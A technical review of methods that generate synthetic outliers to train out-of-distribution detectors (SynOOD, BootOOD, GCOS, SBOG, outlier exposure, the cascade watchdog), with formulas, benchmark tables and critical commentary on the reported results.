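Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the main object in a real image. Their method, SynOOD, uses an image-recognition model to list everything in the image except that object. For a photograph of a panda, the list might include bamboo, leaves and a railing. The list is the prompt for a version of Stable Diffusion normally used to fill in missing parts of a picture. SynOOD lets this version redraw the whole picture, but starts it from a noisy copy of the original, so some of the layout and colours survive.

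An ordinary ImageNet classifier then computes the energy of the new image. SynOOD works out how changing the initial noise ε would change a loss L based on this energy, and adjusts the noise:

ε ← ε − r∇L,

where r is the step size. After three rounds, an hourglass in front of a blue background has become blue sky with clouds and vines, and a set of lipsticks has become flowers. The published formula for L appears to have a sign error. Taken literally, it would lower the energy and make the image look more like the known classes, while the text describes the original subject gradually disappearing.

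How close an image ends up to the distribution depends on how much noise the method adds to the original, the size of the steps and the number of rounds. The procedure does not check that the image is just outside the distribution.

Li and colleagues used 50,000 of these images to improve NegLabel, a detector that compares an image with the names of the known classes and about 11,000 other words. An image is suspect if it matches the other words too well. Training adjusted the representations of about half the other words and a layer added to CLIP's image encoder. With ImageNet as the training set and 5% of normal images flagged, the average share of outliers missed across four outlier datasets fell from 25.4% to 14.3%. Images generated from the other words without steering reduced it only to 21.9%, so steering accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

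The gain over newer detectors was smaller and uneven. CSP, the best of the others on this average, missed 17.5% of outliers. On Places, a set of scene photographs, SynOOD missed 12.1% and CSP missed 29.3%. But on SUN, another set of scenes, SynOOD missed 20.5%, while the detector AdaNeg missed only 9.5%.

The images were meant to help with near-OOD inputs, but they raised the AUROC on the near group of the OpenOOD benchmark only from 75.5% to 77.6%. Several methods that didn't use a diffusion model to generate outliers did better, up to 82.2%. Li and colleagues point out that those methods trained on all of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million images, while SynOOD used 50,000. On the far group, SynOOD had the highest AUROC in the comparison, 96.2%.

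### BootOOD

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) returns to feature space and makes outliers by mixing normal examples. The method first trains a classifier until it makes almost no errors on its training images. By then, the features of each class have usually shrunk towards a single point, and the class averages are spread evenly around a common centre, all at the same distance m from it. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse.

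BootOOD then takes the features h_i and h_j of two images from different classes and mixes them:

h = λh_i + (1 − λ)h_j,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If both examples sit exactly at their class averages, the distance of the mixture from the centre is

m √[1 − 2λ(1 − λ)(1 + 1/(C − 1))],

where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, an equal mixture lies at 0.67m and a 90:10 mixture at 0.89m. An extra part of the network learns to place the mixtures on one of several shells closer to the centre than normal examples, and another loss discourages them from pointing towards any class. After training, the developer discards the extra part and applies an ordinary score to the classifier.

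The mixing proportion λ determines how close a mixture is to a normal example, and the method sets no minimum distance between them. When λ is near 0 or 1, the mixture is almost a copy of a normal example.

Wang and colleagues report results only for near outliers. The AUROC was 92.4% with CIFAR-10 as the training set, 83.1% with CIFAR-100 and 84.2% with ImageNet-200. These figures are 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points higher than Denipitiyage and colleagues' results for the better of the softmax and nearest-neighbour scores on the same benchmark. The gains are modest, but near outliers are where detection is hardest to improve. Removing the shells lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 more than removing any other component.

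Wang and colleagues used a different final score for each dataset: the length of the feature vector for CIFAR-10, the spread of the class probabilities for CIFAR-100 and the softmax score for ImageNet-200. They say they chose each score on validation data containing only normal images, but such data can't show which score detects outliers best. The choice matters a great deal, because on CIFAR-100 a score based on feature-vector length had an AUROC of 43.1%, worse than guessing, even though the training is supposed to make outliers' feature vectors shorter.

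### Geometrically constrained outlier synthesis

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, set both a lower and an upper limit on how unusual an outlier may be. Their method, GCOS, starts from the average features μ of a class and looks for directions in which the training features vary little. Principal component analysis finds these directions by sorting all directions by how much the data vary along them. GCOS sets aside those that account for the first 90% or so of the variance and uses the rest. An outlier is then

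z = μ + αv,

where v is one of the low-variance directions, or their average, and α is the size of the step.

To choose α, the method computes the Mahalanobis distances of normal examples held back from training. It finds the step sizes at which the outlier's distance equals the 95th and 99th percentiles of those distances, then picks a random α between the two. A shorter step is enough to leave the distribution in a low-variance direction. For example, if the percentiles of the squared distances are 16 and 25, α must lie between √(16 × 0.04) = 0.8 and √(25 × 0.04) = 1.0 in a direction with a variance of 0.04, and between 8 and 10 in a direction with a variance of 4.

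The limits adjust to each class and move with the features as training continues. They don't guarantee that the outliers are abnormal, because 5% of the held-back normal examples are by definition beyond the inner limit. Most of those examples probably deviate a little in many directions, while a GCOS outlier deviates only in directions where normal examples rarely do.

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on four near-OOD tasks. The outliers were digits in unfamiliar colours (Colored MNIST), dog breeds missing from the training set, defective versions of industrial products (MVTec), and retinal images showing diseases other than diabetic retinopathy. The table shows the AUROC. NCIS extends Dream-OOD with a more flexible model of the features.

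| Training | Colored digits | Dog breeds | Defective products | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic outliers | 85.6% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 69.7% |
| VOS | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 73.4% |
| NCIS | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 75.3% |
| GCOS | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 79.2% |

Compared with training without outliers, VOS was much worse at detecting defective products, and Dream-OOD was much worse on dog breeds. GCOS improved detection on all four tasks and had the best average, but on the retinal images it still missed 73% of outliers when it flagged 5% of normal images.

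Some of these tests were probably very small. On the defective products, the share of outliers missed was 27.7% without synthetic outliers, 70.8% with VOS, 23.1% with GCOS and 3.1% with NCIS. All four percentages match whole numbers of images out of 65. If the test did have 65 outliers, GCOS missed only three fewer than using no synthetic outliers. The small sample can't explain why VOS did so much worse.

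### Outliers from optimal transport

Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, also use two limits, but one concerns distance from the data and the other concerns meaning. They measure distance with optimal transport, a theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. For a point z and n training examples z_i at distances d(z, z_i), their energy is

E(z) = −ε log [(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(z, zᵢ)/ε)].

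A point's energy is its weighted average distance to the training examples plus a penalty for concentrating the weight on only a few of them, with the weights chosen to minimize this total. The constant ε sets the strength of the penalty. For two training examples at distances 1 and 3 from the point, the energy is 1.07 when ε = 0.1, close to the distance to the nearer example. It rises to 1.57 when ε = 1 and approaches the average distance, 2, when ε is very large.

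The generator, which they call SBOG, works in a space aligned with the class names, as in Dream-OOD:

1. Select the training images with the highest energy.
2. Add random noise to the features of one of them to make several candidates.
3. Reject any candidate whose energy is below a threshold, which would make it too close.
4. Reject any candidate that points too far away from the vector for its class name.
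5. Turn the remaining candidate with the highest energy into an image with Stable Diffusion.

Sun and Liu show that, with squared straight-line distances, the energy gives the same ranking of points as an older technique called kernel density estimation. The third step uses an absolute threshold, which NPOS lacks in practice.

They also tested the generator on time series, such as readings from servers and water plants, changing only how an existing detector made its outliers. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, averaged 0.340 over five datasets with random outliers, 0.390 with nearest-neighbour outliers, 0.393 with kernel density outliers and 0.432 with theirs. F1 also depended on the threshold. It was 0.387 at a loose setting of 0.50, peaked at 0.432 at 0.95 and fell to 0.384 at a very strict 0.99, as one would expect if outliers can be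 too close to the normal data or too far from it. However, about 5% of starting points also produced no usable candidate at the strictest setting.

The limit on meaning raised the share of top image candidates that stayed with their intended class from 38% to 82%. This prevents an outlier for one class from turning into a normal example of another. But a picture that still clearly shows its original class is in-distribution under the usual rule, however strange it looks.

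### How the GAN compares with later generators

Sun and Liu compared generators from several years on the same two training sets. The table gives averages over four outlier datasets for ImageNet-100 and five for CIFAR-100, with the share of outliers missed when the detector flags 5% of normal images. BOOD makes outliers by pushing features across a classifier's decision boundary, and GOOD is another recent generator of image outliers. Neither has public code, so Sun and Liu copied their results from other papers and left them out of the ranking.

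| Generator | ImageNet-100, missed | ImageNet-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, missed | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN (Lee and colleagues) | 85.4% | 67.0% | 87.4% | 69.2% |
| VOS | 49.0% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| NPOS | 44.0% | 89.0% | 46.7% | 85.9% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 92.0% | 40.3% | 90.2% |
| BOOD | 35.4% | 92.4% | 10.7% | 97.4% |
| GOOD | 17.7% | 96.3% | 25.7% | 93.3% |
| SBOG | 15.3% | 96.9% | 12.4% | 97.2% |

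The GAN did much worse than every later method. It caught only 8 to 10 percentage points more outliers than flagging images at random, which would miss 95% of them. VOS and NPOS, which generate no images, did much better on both training sets. With the best generators, detectors now miss fewer than one outlier in six.

The ranking of the later methods is less certain because it depends on the outlier dataset. On ImageNet-100, NPOS missed 9.0% of texture photographs and SBOG 24.3%, but SBOG did far better on the other three datasets. The starting network can also matter more than the generator. NPOS missed 44.0% of outliers in this comparison but 5.8% in Tao and colleagues' ImageNet-100 test, where it started from CLIP.

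These results also provide little evidence about near-OOD detection, because the outliers for CIFAR-100 included house numbers, textures and scenes, which clearly differ from the training photographs. SBOG did worst on the Places365 scenes, missing 47.5% of them.

### Graphs

The same two errors arise with data other than images. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, generate outliers for collections of graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. They train an autoencoder that arranges similar graphs in clusters, then train an agent by trial and reward to move through the space between the clusters. The agent starts halfway between two cluster centres. It pays a penalty for coming too close to a cluster:

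penalty = (1 − (d − r)/δ)² if d < r + δ, and 0 otherwise.

Here d is the agent's distance from the centre of the cluster, r is the distance from that centre to the cluster's farthest member, and δ is a safety margin. The penalty is 1 at the edge of the cluster and shrinks to 0 at the end of the margin. The method also confines the agent to a sphere that just encloses all the training graphs. The autoencoder's decoder turns the points the agent visits into artificial graphs.

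These graphs improved an existing detector, GOOD-D, on all ten pairs of datasets, raising its average AUROC from 72.2% to 83.4%. Replacing the trained agent with a simpler method removed most of the benefit. On one pair of molecule datasets, the AUROC was 94.8% with the agent, about 77.5% with the simpler method and 75.8% for GOOD-D alone. The limits still depend on single examples, so one unusual training graph can enlarge a cluster or the whole sphere.

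### Street scenes

A self-driving car has to locate unfamiliar objects as well as recognise that they are unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, such as animals and household items. They used Stable Diffusion to paint these objects into photographs, either on the road or in place of a known object. They then trained an object detector on the pictures, with one extra class for outliers.

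The diffusion model sometimes failed to follow the prompt. In 1,307 cases it replaced a car with another car, which would then have been labeled "OOD". Ilyas and colleagues checked each edit with a second model, which finds objects from a text description. If it found the original kind of object, they restored the original image. Restoring the car images raised the average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. This measure is higher when boxes are accurate and false alarms are few. They also discarded edits in which the second model found no object.

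On RoadObstacle, a set of real photographs of objects on roads, the detector trained with painted objects found 474 of 557 obstacles (85%), with 471 false alarms. VOS, trained on the same street scenes without the painted objects, found 16 (3%), with 17 false alarms. About half of each method's alarms were real. VOS can only flag an object if its detector has already drawn a box around it, and that detector had learned to treat most unfamiliar objects as background.

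The painted objects didn't have to match those in the test photographs. Ilyas and colleagues removed 20 kinds of painted object that also appeared in the photographs and, separately, 20 kinds that did not. Performance fell by similar amounts in both cases, which suggests that variety matters more than predicting which objects will appear. Adding the extra class lowered average precision on ordinary street objects by about two percentage points.

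## Generated outliers compared with real ones as training data

Photographs and text are plentiful online, and most are outliers for a classifier with a narrow task, so a developer could train a detector on real outliers instead of generated ones. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed this in 2018, called it outlier exposure, and tested it directly against Lee and colleagues' GAN.

### Outlier exposure

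Outlier exposure adds a term to whatever loss ℓ the model already minimises:

E_in[ℓ(f(x), y) + λ E_out[ℓ_OE(f(x′), f(x), y)]].

Here f is the model, x is a normal example with label y, x′ is a real outlier, and λ sets the weight of the new term. For a classifier that uses the softmax score, ℓ_OE is the cross-entropy between the uniform prediction U and the actual one:

H(U, p) = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′).

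The cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the predicted distribution p equals KL(U ‖ p) + log K. The number of classes K is fixed, so minimising this cross-entropy has the same effect as minimising the outlier term in Lee and colleagues' confidence loss, which differs only in the source of its outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly fine-tuned trained classifiers with the new term. For small images, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. For larger images they came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and for text from Wikipedia articles. The team chose λ using separate validation outliers, so the test outliers played no part in training or tuning.

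The table shows the share of normal inputs that the softmax score wrongly flagged, averaged over several kinds of outlier.

| Training set | Outliers detected | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 95% | 63.5% | 28.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | 90% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
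| TREC (questions) | 90% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST (film reviews) | 90% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The method also works with density models, which have no class probabilities to flatten. For PixelCNN++, the extra loss is zero only if the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds the normal image's by at least the number of pixels. Adding this loss largely corrected the backwards ranking of house numbers and CIFAR-10 images, raising the AUROC from 15.8% to 75.8%. But a threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers still flagged 86.9% of the CIFAR-10 images.

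### The test against a GAN

Hendrycks and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' code to compare real outliers with generated ones. They trained one classifier normally and another jointly with the GAN, then trained the second further on real outliers.

| Training set | Measure | Ordinary training | With GAN | With GAN, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | False positive rate at 95% detection | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
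| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | False positive rate at 95% detection | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

On CIFAR-10 the GAN improved the AUROC but raised the false positive rate at 95% detection. This is possible because 100% minus the AUROC is the false positive rate averaged over all detection rates. The GAN lowered that average from 11.9% to 10.4%, so it must have reduced false positives at other detection rates while making the last few outliers harder to detect.

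The last column doesn't isolate the effect of real outliers, because that network had also trained with the GAN. But in the main experiments, outlier exposure without a GAN reduced false alarms to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on CIFAR-100, so the GAN was not essential.

The GAN may have done worse here than in Lee and colleagues' paper because it ran with default settings and a single model was tested on every kind of outlier. Lee and colleagues had tuned a new model for each kind. Hendrycks and colleagues did not try the GAN on larger images or text because it could not generate them reliably.

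Adding random noise to normal images, an easier way of making outliers, also failed. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers.

### How much variety the outliers need

Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The average area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and further classes barely helped. More classes normally also mean more images, so the improvement could come from either variety or quantity. Two other results suggest that variety matters more. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers were 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which show only ten kinds of object. The same number of images from the much more varied Tiny Images collection worked almost as well as a larger sample.

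The training outliers didn't have to resemble the test outliers. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. For film reviews, replacing Wikipedia with Project Gutenberg books as the source of outliers changed the AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

Very few real outliers are sometimes enough to train a good detector. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) treated one of 30 ImageNet classes as normal and the other 29 as anomalies. They trained an ordinary classifier to tell the normal class from random photographs of things outside the 30 classes. With only 64 of these photographs, the classifier beat the best earlier detector in their comparison, which had an AUROC of 85.7%. With the full collection of photographs, it reached 97.7%.

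However, the task is easier with a single normal class. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found that detectors needed more outliers when the normal data covered many classes, as it does for most classifiers. When there are very few outliers, the choice of outliers also matters. The team searched for the best and worst single training outlier for each of ten ImageNet classes, and the classifier's average AUROC was 75.5% with the best and 26.3% with the worst.

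Ruff and colleagues suggest that one photograph is so informative because it contains patterns at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout. When they blurred the 64 outliers, which removes the fine patterns, the AUROC fell quickly. But blurring also lets the classifier separate sharp normal images from blurred outliers without learning anything about their content, so the experiment doesn't show why a few photographs are so informative.

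### Closeness, and a case for separate detectors

Such shortcuts are one reason for choosing outliers close to the training data. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues got much better detection after editing the outliers to look more like the normal text. For a character-level model, for example, they lowercased the Wikipedia text and removed characters that never appeared in the training data, because the model could otherwise have recognised an outlier by a capital letter.

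Training on close outliers doesn't improve detection of every kind of outlier, though. In another experiment, giving more weight to the training outliers that were hardest to detect made the detector better at detecting the hardest test outliers but slightly worse at detecting images such as random noise, which look nothing like photographs even in small patches.

This result supports using separate detectors for near and far inputs. A single detector has to divide its training between them, so extra weight on hard outliers leaves less for easy ones. With two detectors, one can train entirely on outliers near the edge of the data, while the other handles inputs that plainly differ from the data, perhaps with a score such as reconstruction error that needs no training outliers. The case isn't conclusive, because the drop in performance on noise was slight and Hendrycks and colleagues did not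 test separate detectors. A single detector trained on a better mixture of near and far outliers might work just as well, without the false alarms a second one would add.

Near outliers may also be a poor choice when a detector is trained with very few outliers. Among the single outliers that Liznerski and colleagues tested, those with colours similar to the normal images were more often among the worst.

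### Overlap with the test outliers

Training on real outliers can make a detector look better than it is if the test outliers resemble them too closely. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in the first version of their OpenOOD benchmark, where some classes appeared in both the training and test outliers. Recognising those classes is ordinary classification, because the detector has already seen labelled examples of them.

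Version 1.5 keeps the training outlier classes separate from the test classes. For the CIFAR sets, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets, and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes. They took the training outliers from the remaining 597. They provided no training outliers for the full ImageNet benchmark because they found it hard to collect images that didn't overlap with the test outliers.

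A test can still be easy when the training and test outliers come from separate classes. The 597 classes and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues attribute outlier exposure's best near-OOD result to this similarity. The original experiments have a related weakness, because both CIFAR sets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of the training outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but that doesn't remove other photographs of the same subjects. Training on photographs of CIFAR-100 classes would make CIFAR-100 easier to detect as an outlier dataset.

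*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Detectors train on far outliers for near-OOD tests and on near outliers for far-OOD tests. This prevents overlap, but it also means that no detector can train on near outliers for a near-OOD test.

The outlier set can also overlap with the normal data. A cat photograph left in the Tiny Images collection would teach a CIFAR-10 detector to flag cats. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the SCOOD benchmark, which deliberately mixes normal images into the outlier set so that a method has to separate them before it can learn from the rest.

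Large pretrained models may also have seen the test anomalies during training. Liznerski and colleagues gave CLIP only the name of the normal class and no further training images, and it reached an AUROC of 98.5% with single CIFAR-10 classes as normal. A classifier trained on normal images and real outliers reached 96.1%. But CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images, which probably included many pictures of the classes treated as anomalies. On handwritten digits, its AUROC was only 59.0%, but it rose to 96.0% after CLIP was trained on normal digits, with handwritten letters as outliers.

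### Near and far results in OpenOOD v1.5

The table gives AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. OpenGAN uses a GAN's discriminator as the detector, and VOS samples outliers in feature space.

| Training set | Outliers | Softmax score | OpenGAN | VOS | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 53.7% | 87.7% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 54.6% | 90.8% | 96.0% |
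| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 66.0% | 80.9% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 67.9% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 59.8% | 82.5% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 73.2% | 91.0% | 89.0% |

Real outliers gave the best near-OOD result for all three training sets, by a wide margin for the CIFAR sets and a small one for ImageNet-200. They were less useful for detecting far outliers. For ImageNet-200, far-OOD detection was slightly worse with them than with the plain softmax score. NPOS, another feature-space generator, reached 94.5% on the far group but only 79.4% on the near group.

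Outlier exposure lowered classification accuracy by less than one percentage point on ordinary test images, but the loss can be much larger on familiar classes in a new style. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy on such inputs by more than 10%, because the model learns to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images. This is a serious drawback for a classifier that must handle changes in lighting or image quality.

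### Specialised fields

Random photographs are least useful as training outliers when the outliers to be detected differ from normal inputs only in small details. The MVTec dataset, for example, contains images of normal and defective industrial products, including screws. Liznerski and colleagues trained detectors to separate the normal products from ImageNet photographs. Their two methods reached AUROCs of about 70% and 66%, while the best detector they cite reached about 99%. Adding more photographs made little difference. A detector can distinguish a screw from a cat without using any detail of the thread, so it doesn't have to learn what a damaged thread looks like.

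The problem was milder for textures. When one texture was normal and the others were anomalies, training on ImageNet photographs gave an AUROC of about 73%, compared with 97.7% for the 30 ImageNet classes.

Suitable real outliers may not exist in such fields. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) points out that they can be rare, specific to one field or expensive to collect. According to Wang and colleagues, even a carefully chosen collection may not match the fine distinctions in a near-OOD task. A generator that starts from the normal data can at least produce outliers of the right general kind. Liznerski and colleagues note that several leading methods for industrial images train on artificial defects.

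### Newer generators against real outliers

Lee and colleagues' GAN does not represent today's generated outliers well. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) compares 100,000 images from Dream-OOD, which uses a diffusion model, with 300,000 real images, using CIFAR-100 as the training set. At a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images, the detector missed 40.3% of outliers after training on generated images and 54.3% after training on real ones. The AUROC was slightly higher with real images (91.3%) than with generated ones (90.2%).

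Later generators seem clearly ahead on tests of this kind. Sun and Liu's generator missed only 12.4% in what was probably the same test, since their comparison gives the same figures for Dream-OOD. But the outliers in these tests are mostly far ones. Karzanov and Detyniecki make the same criticism of the datasets commonly used in outlier exposure studies. Their generator did well on near outliers, but on those datasets it was competitive without leading consistently.

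Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, tested generated outliers on unfamiliar models of aircraft and cars. The method, ASCOOD, needs no separate generator. It computes how each pixel of a training image x affects the logit of the correct class,

G = ∂z_c/∂x,

keeps only the strongest 10% of these values, and adds a multiple of them to the image. A large enough change destroys the object while raising the logit of its class, so the result is an outlier that the classifier is likely to label confidently. Subtracting the values instead lowered the AUROC on aircraft from 89.8% to 83.6%.

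| Training | Unfamiliar aircraft, AUROC | Unfamiliar cars, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers (softmax score) | 80.5% | 87.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 82.9% | 85.6% |
| MixOE (real outliers blended with normal images) | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| ASCOOD | 89.8% | 91.9% |

The real outliers in this comparison were photographs of scenes, from which a detector can learn little about the differences between two airliners. On cars, plain outlier exposure with these photographs made detection worse than using no outliers, although blending them with normal images improved it. The comparison therefore supports generating outliers in a field without suitable real ones, but it doesn't show that generated outliers would work better than real pictures of other aircraft. ASCOOD also rescales the classifier's features and uses a different final score. The rescaling explains little of its lead on aircraft, since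 the AUROC was still 88.7% without rescaling.

Regmi also tested far outliers, with CIFAR-100 as the training set. On the four datasets in OpenOOD's far group, AUROC averaged 89.4% for ASCOOD and 86.7% for outlier exposure, well above the 81.4% that Zhang and colleagues reported for outlier exposure. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Regmi trained the classifier with outliers from the start, so their results may understate how much real outliers can help detection.

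Language models have also made it practical to generate text outliers, which the GAN could not do. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3 to write outliers for two classifiers, one of toxic online comments and one of harmful chatbot answers. They compared this text with real outliers from the same datasets as the test outliers, an ideal case because a developer would not normally have such examples.

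For far outliers, which were mathematics and programming problems, both kinds of training gave AUROCs of almost 100%. The results for near outliers were less even:

| Normal text | Near outliers | Softmax score | Generated outliers | Real outliers from the test source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Film reviews | 54.3% | 97.7% | 99.99% |
| Online comments | ToxiGen (statements about social groups) | 65.8% | 96.6% | 98.7% |
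| Chatbot answers, one type of harm | Other types of harm, first pair | 72.0% | 84.6% | 94.5% |
| Chatbot answers, one type of harm | Other types of harm, second pair | 53.6% | 74.4% | 86.4% |

Training on generated outliers worked far better than training without outliers in every test. It almost matched the ideal case of training on real outliers when the outliers came from a different dataset than the normal text, but fell 10 to 12 percentage points short when both came from the same collection and differed only in the type of harm.

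## A two-layer detector step by step

Reconstruction error can detect outliers without using any in training, but it tends to miss those that resemble normal data. A classifier trained on generated outliers can specialise in these cases. *Cascade watchdog* (Amigo, Bui and colleagues, 2022; first version posted in 2021) uses the two methods in sequence. "Watchdog" is the group's name for a detector that guards a classifier. Bui's doctoral dissertation, *Neural network watchdog for out-of-distribution input mitigation* (2021), was also about such detectors.

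The normal data are MNIST digits and the test outliers are Fashion-MNIST images of clothing. An autoencoder flags every image whose reconstruction error exceeds 5. A binary classifier then checks the images that pass, and the system treats an image as normal only if neither layer flags it. Both layers run before the network that labels the digits and don't change it, so they can't make its labels less accurate, as Lee and colleagues' joint training could.

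Amigo and colleagues build the system in three steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on digits, with a middle layer of 16 numbers.
2. Train a generator to turn each digit into an image at a chosen distance from the digits, and make one such image for each of 50,000 training digits.
3. Train the binary classifier, an ordinary convolutional network, to tell the digits from the generated images.

Each step depends on the one before it. Bui and colleagues note that anyone who adjusts the autoencoder must also adjust the generator and the binary classifier.

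### One error in two units

The paper measures the same error on two scales. The first layer's threshold applies to the square root of the summed squared pixel errors,

L_AE(x, x̂) = √Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

while the generator's settings use the root mean square error (RMSE), which divides the sum by the number of pixels before taking the root. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so

L_AE = √784 × RMSE = 28 × RMSE.

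The threshold of 5 therefore corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.179. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a reconstruction has an error of 5 if 25 pixels are completely wrong, white instead of black, and the other 759 are perfect. The error is also 5 if every pixel is off by about 0.179.

### The generator's loss

The generator takes a digit x and produces an image y. The frozen autoencoder from the first step then produces a reconstruction of y, written R(y). Write s for the RMSE between y and its source digit x, and r for the RMSE between y and R(y). The loss averages four terms and has one setting, the target distance T:

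L = (a + b + c + d)/4,

where

- a = |s − T|
- b = s − T if s is above T, and 0 otherwise
- c = |r − T|
- d = r − T if r is above T, and 0 otherwise.

The terms a and b keep the generated image at distance T from its own digit. The terms c and d keep its reconstruction error at T, so that the image is somewhat unfamiliar to the autoencoder. Because b and d are zero for distances below T, an image that is too far away gets twice the penalty of one that is too close by the same amount.

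The table uses T = 0.1375, the value Amigo and colleagues settled on. It shows the loss for one image whose distances are both 0.01 below the target and another whose distances are both 0.01 above it.

| Term | Just inside (both distances 0.1275) | Just outside (both distances 0.1475) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| b | 0 | 0.010 |
| c | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| d | 0 | 0.010 |
| Loss L | 0.005 | 0.010 |

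On the first layer's scale, these images are at 3.57 and 4.13, and the target is at 28 × 0.1375 = 3.85. All three are below the threshold of 5, so the first layer would accept both images.

There is a geometric reason for using two distances. We can treat the digits as points on a surface and assume that R(y) is the point on it closest to y. If R(y) is at distance T from y, no point on the surface is closer. The digit x is also on the surface at distance T from y, so it is a closest point too, and the line from x to y leaves the surface at a right angle. The generator therefore moves directly away from the surface, much as Vernekar and colleagues did with their autoencoder.

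This picture is approximate because an autoencoder's reconstruction need not be the closest point on the surface, and real digits don't lie exactly on the surface. Bui and Marks (2021) tested a separate autoencoder in *Symbiotic Hybrid Neural Network Watchdog For Outlier Detection*, and its average error on digits was 1.05, more than a quarter of the target distance of 3.85.

### Where the generated images end up

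With T = 0.1375, the images generated to mark the boundary had an average error of 4.14, which is below the first layer's threshold of 5. This makes sense because the second layer only receives images with errors of 5 or less and has to recognise the outliers among them.

With T at about 0.2, above the best setting, the average error was about 5.25. The first layer would already flag a typical generated image, so the second layer would be training for inputs it never receives. With T = 0.05, below the best setting, the average was about 1.3, close to the average for real digits in Bui and Marks's test. The second layer would then learn to flag images that the autoencoder reconstructs about as well as digits. Amigo and colleagues don't give detection rates for these two settings, so it is unclear how sharply performance drops on either side of the best one.

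The average of 4.14 is also slightly above the target of 3.85, despite the double penalty for overshooting. If the generator could move all its distances up or down together, the loss would be lowest with only a third of them beyond T. A few images with large errors could have raised the average, or training may have stopped short of the best balance. The paper also uses L_AE for both the reconstruction error and the distance between a digit and its generated partner. The comparison with the threshold suggests that 4.14 is a reconstruction error, but the paper leaves this unclear.

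The average also doesn't show how widely the errors vary. Some of the generated images may have errors above 5, and others may still be legible digits. Completely changing about 17 of an image's 784 pixels is enough to put it 4.14 from its source digit, and the digit can still be legible after that. The binary classifier would nonetheless learn to classify such an image as an outlier.

### A generator without an opponent

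Amigo and colleagues call the generator a GAN, but it lacks the competition between generator and discriminator that defines one. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proved in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) that, with ideal networks, this competition ends when the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator gives every image a 50% probability of being real.

In the cascade watchdog, the autoencoder replaces the discriminator and finishes training before the generator starts, so the generator minimises a fixed loss. This prevents the cycling that can occur when two networks are trained against each other. Training can still fail, and the paper reports that the generator collapses when T is too large, at roughly 0.3 or above.

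Using an autoencoder as the judge is compatible with a real GAN. Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun (2016), in *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks*, built one in which the discriminator D is an autoencoder and its output is the reconstruction error. It learns by minimising

D(x) + max{0, m − D(G(z))},

where G(z) is an image generated from random numbers z and m is a margin. The first term lowers the error on real images, and the second raises the error on generated ones until it reaches m. In their MNIST experiments m was 10, so a real image with an error of 1 and a generated one with an error of 4 would give a loss of 1 + 6 = 7. The generator meanwhile tries to lower D(G(z)).

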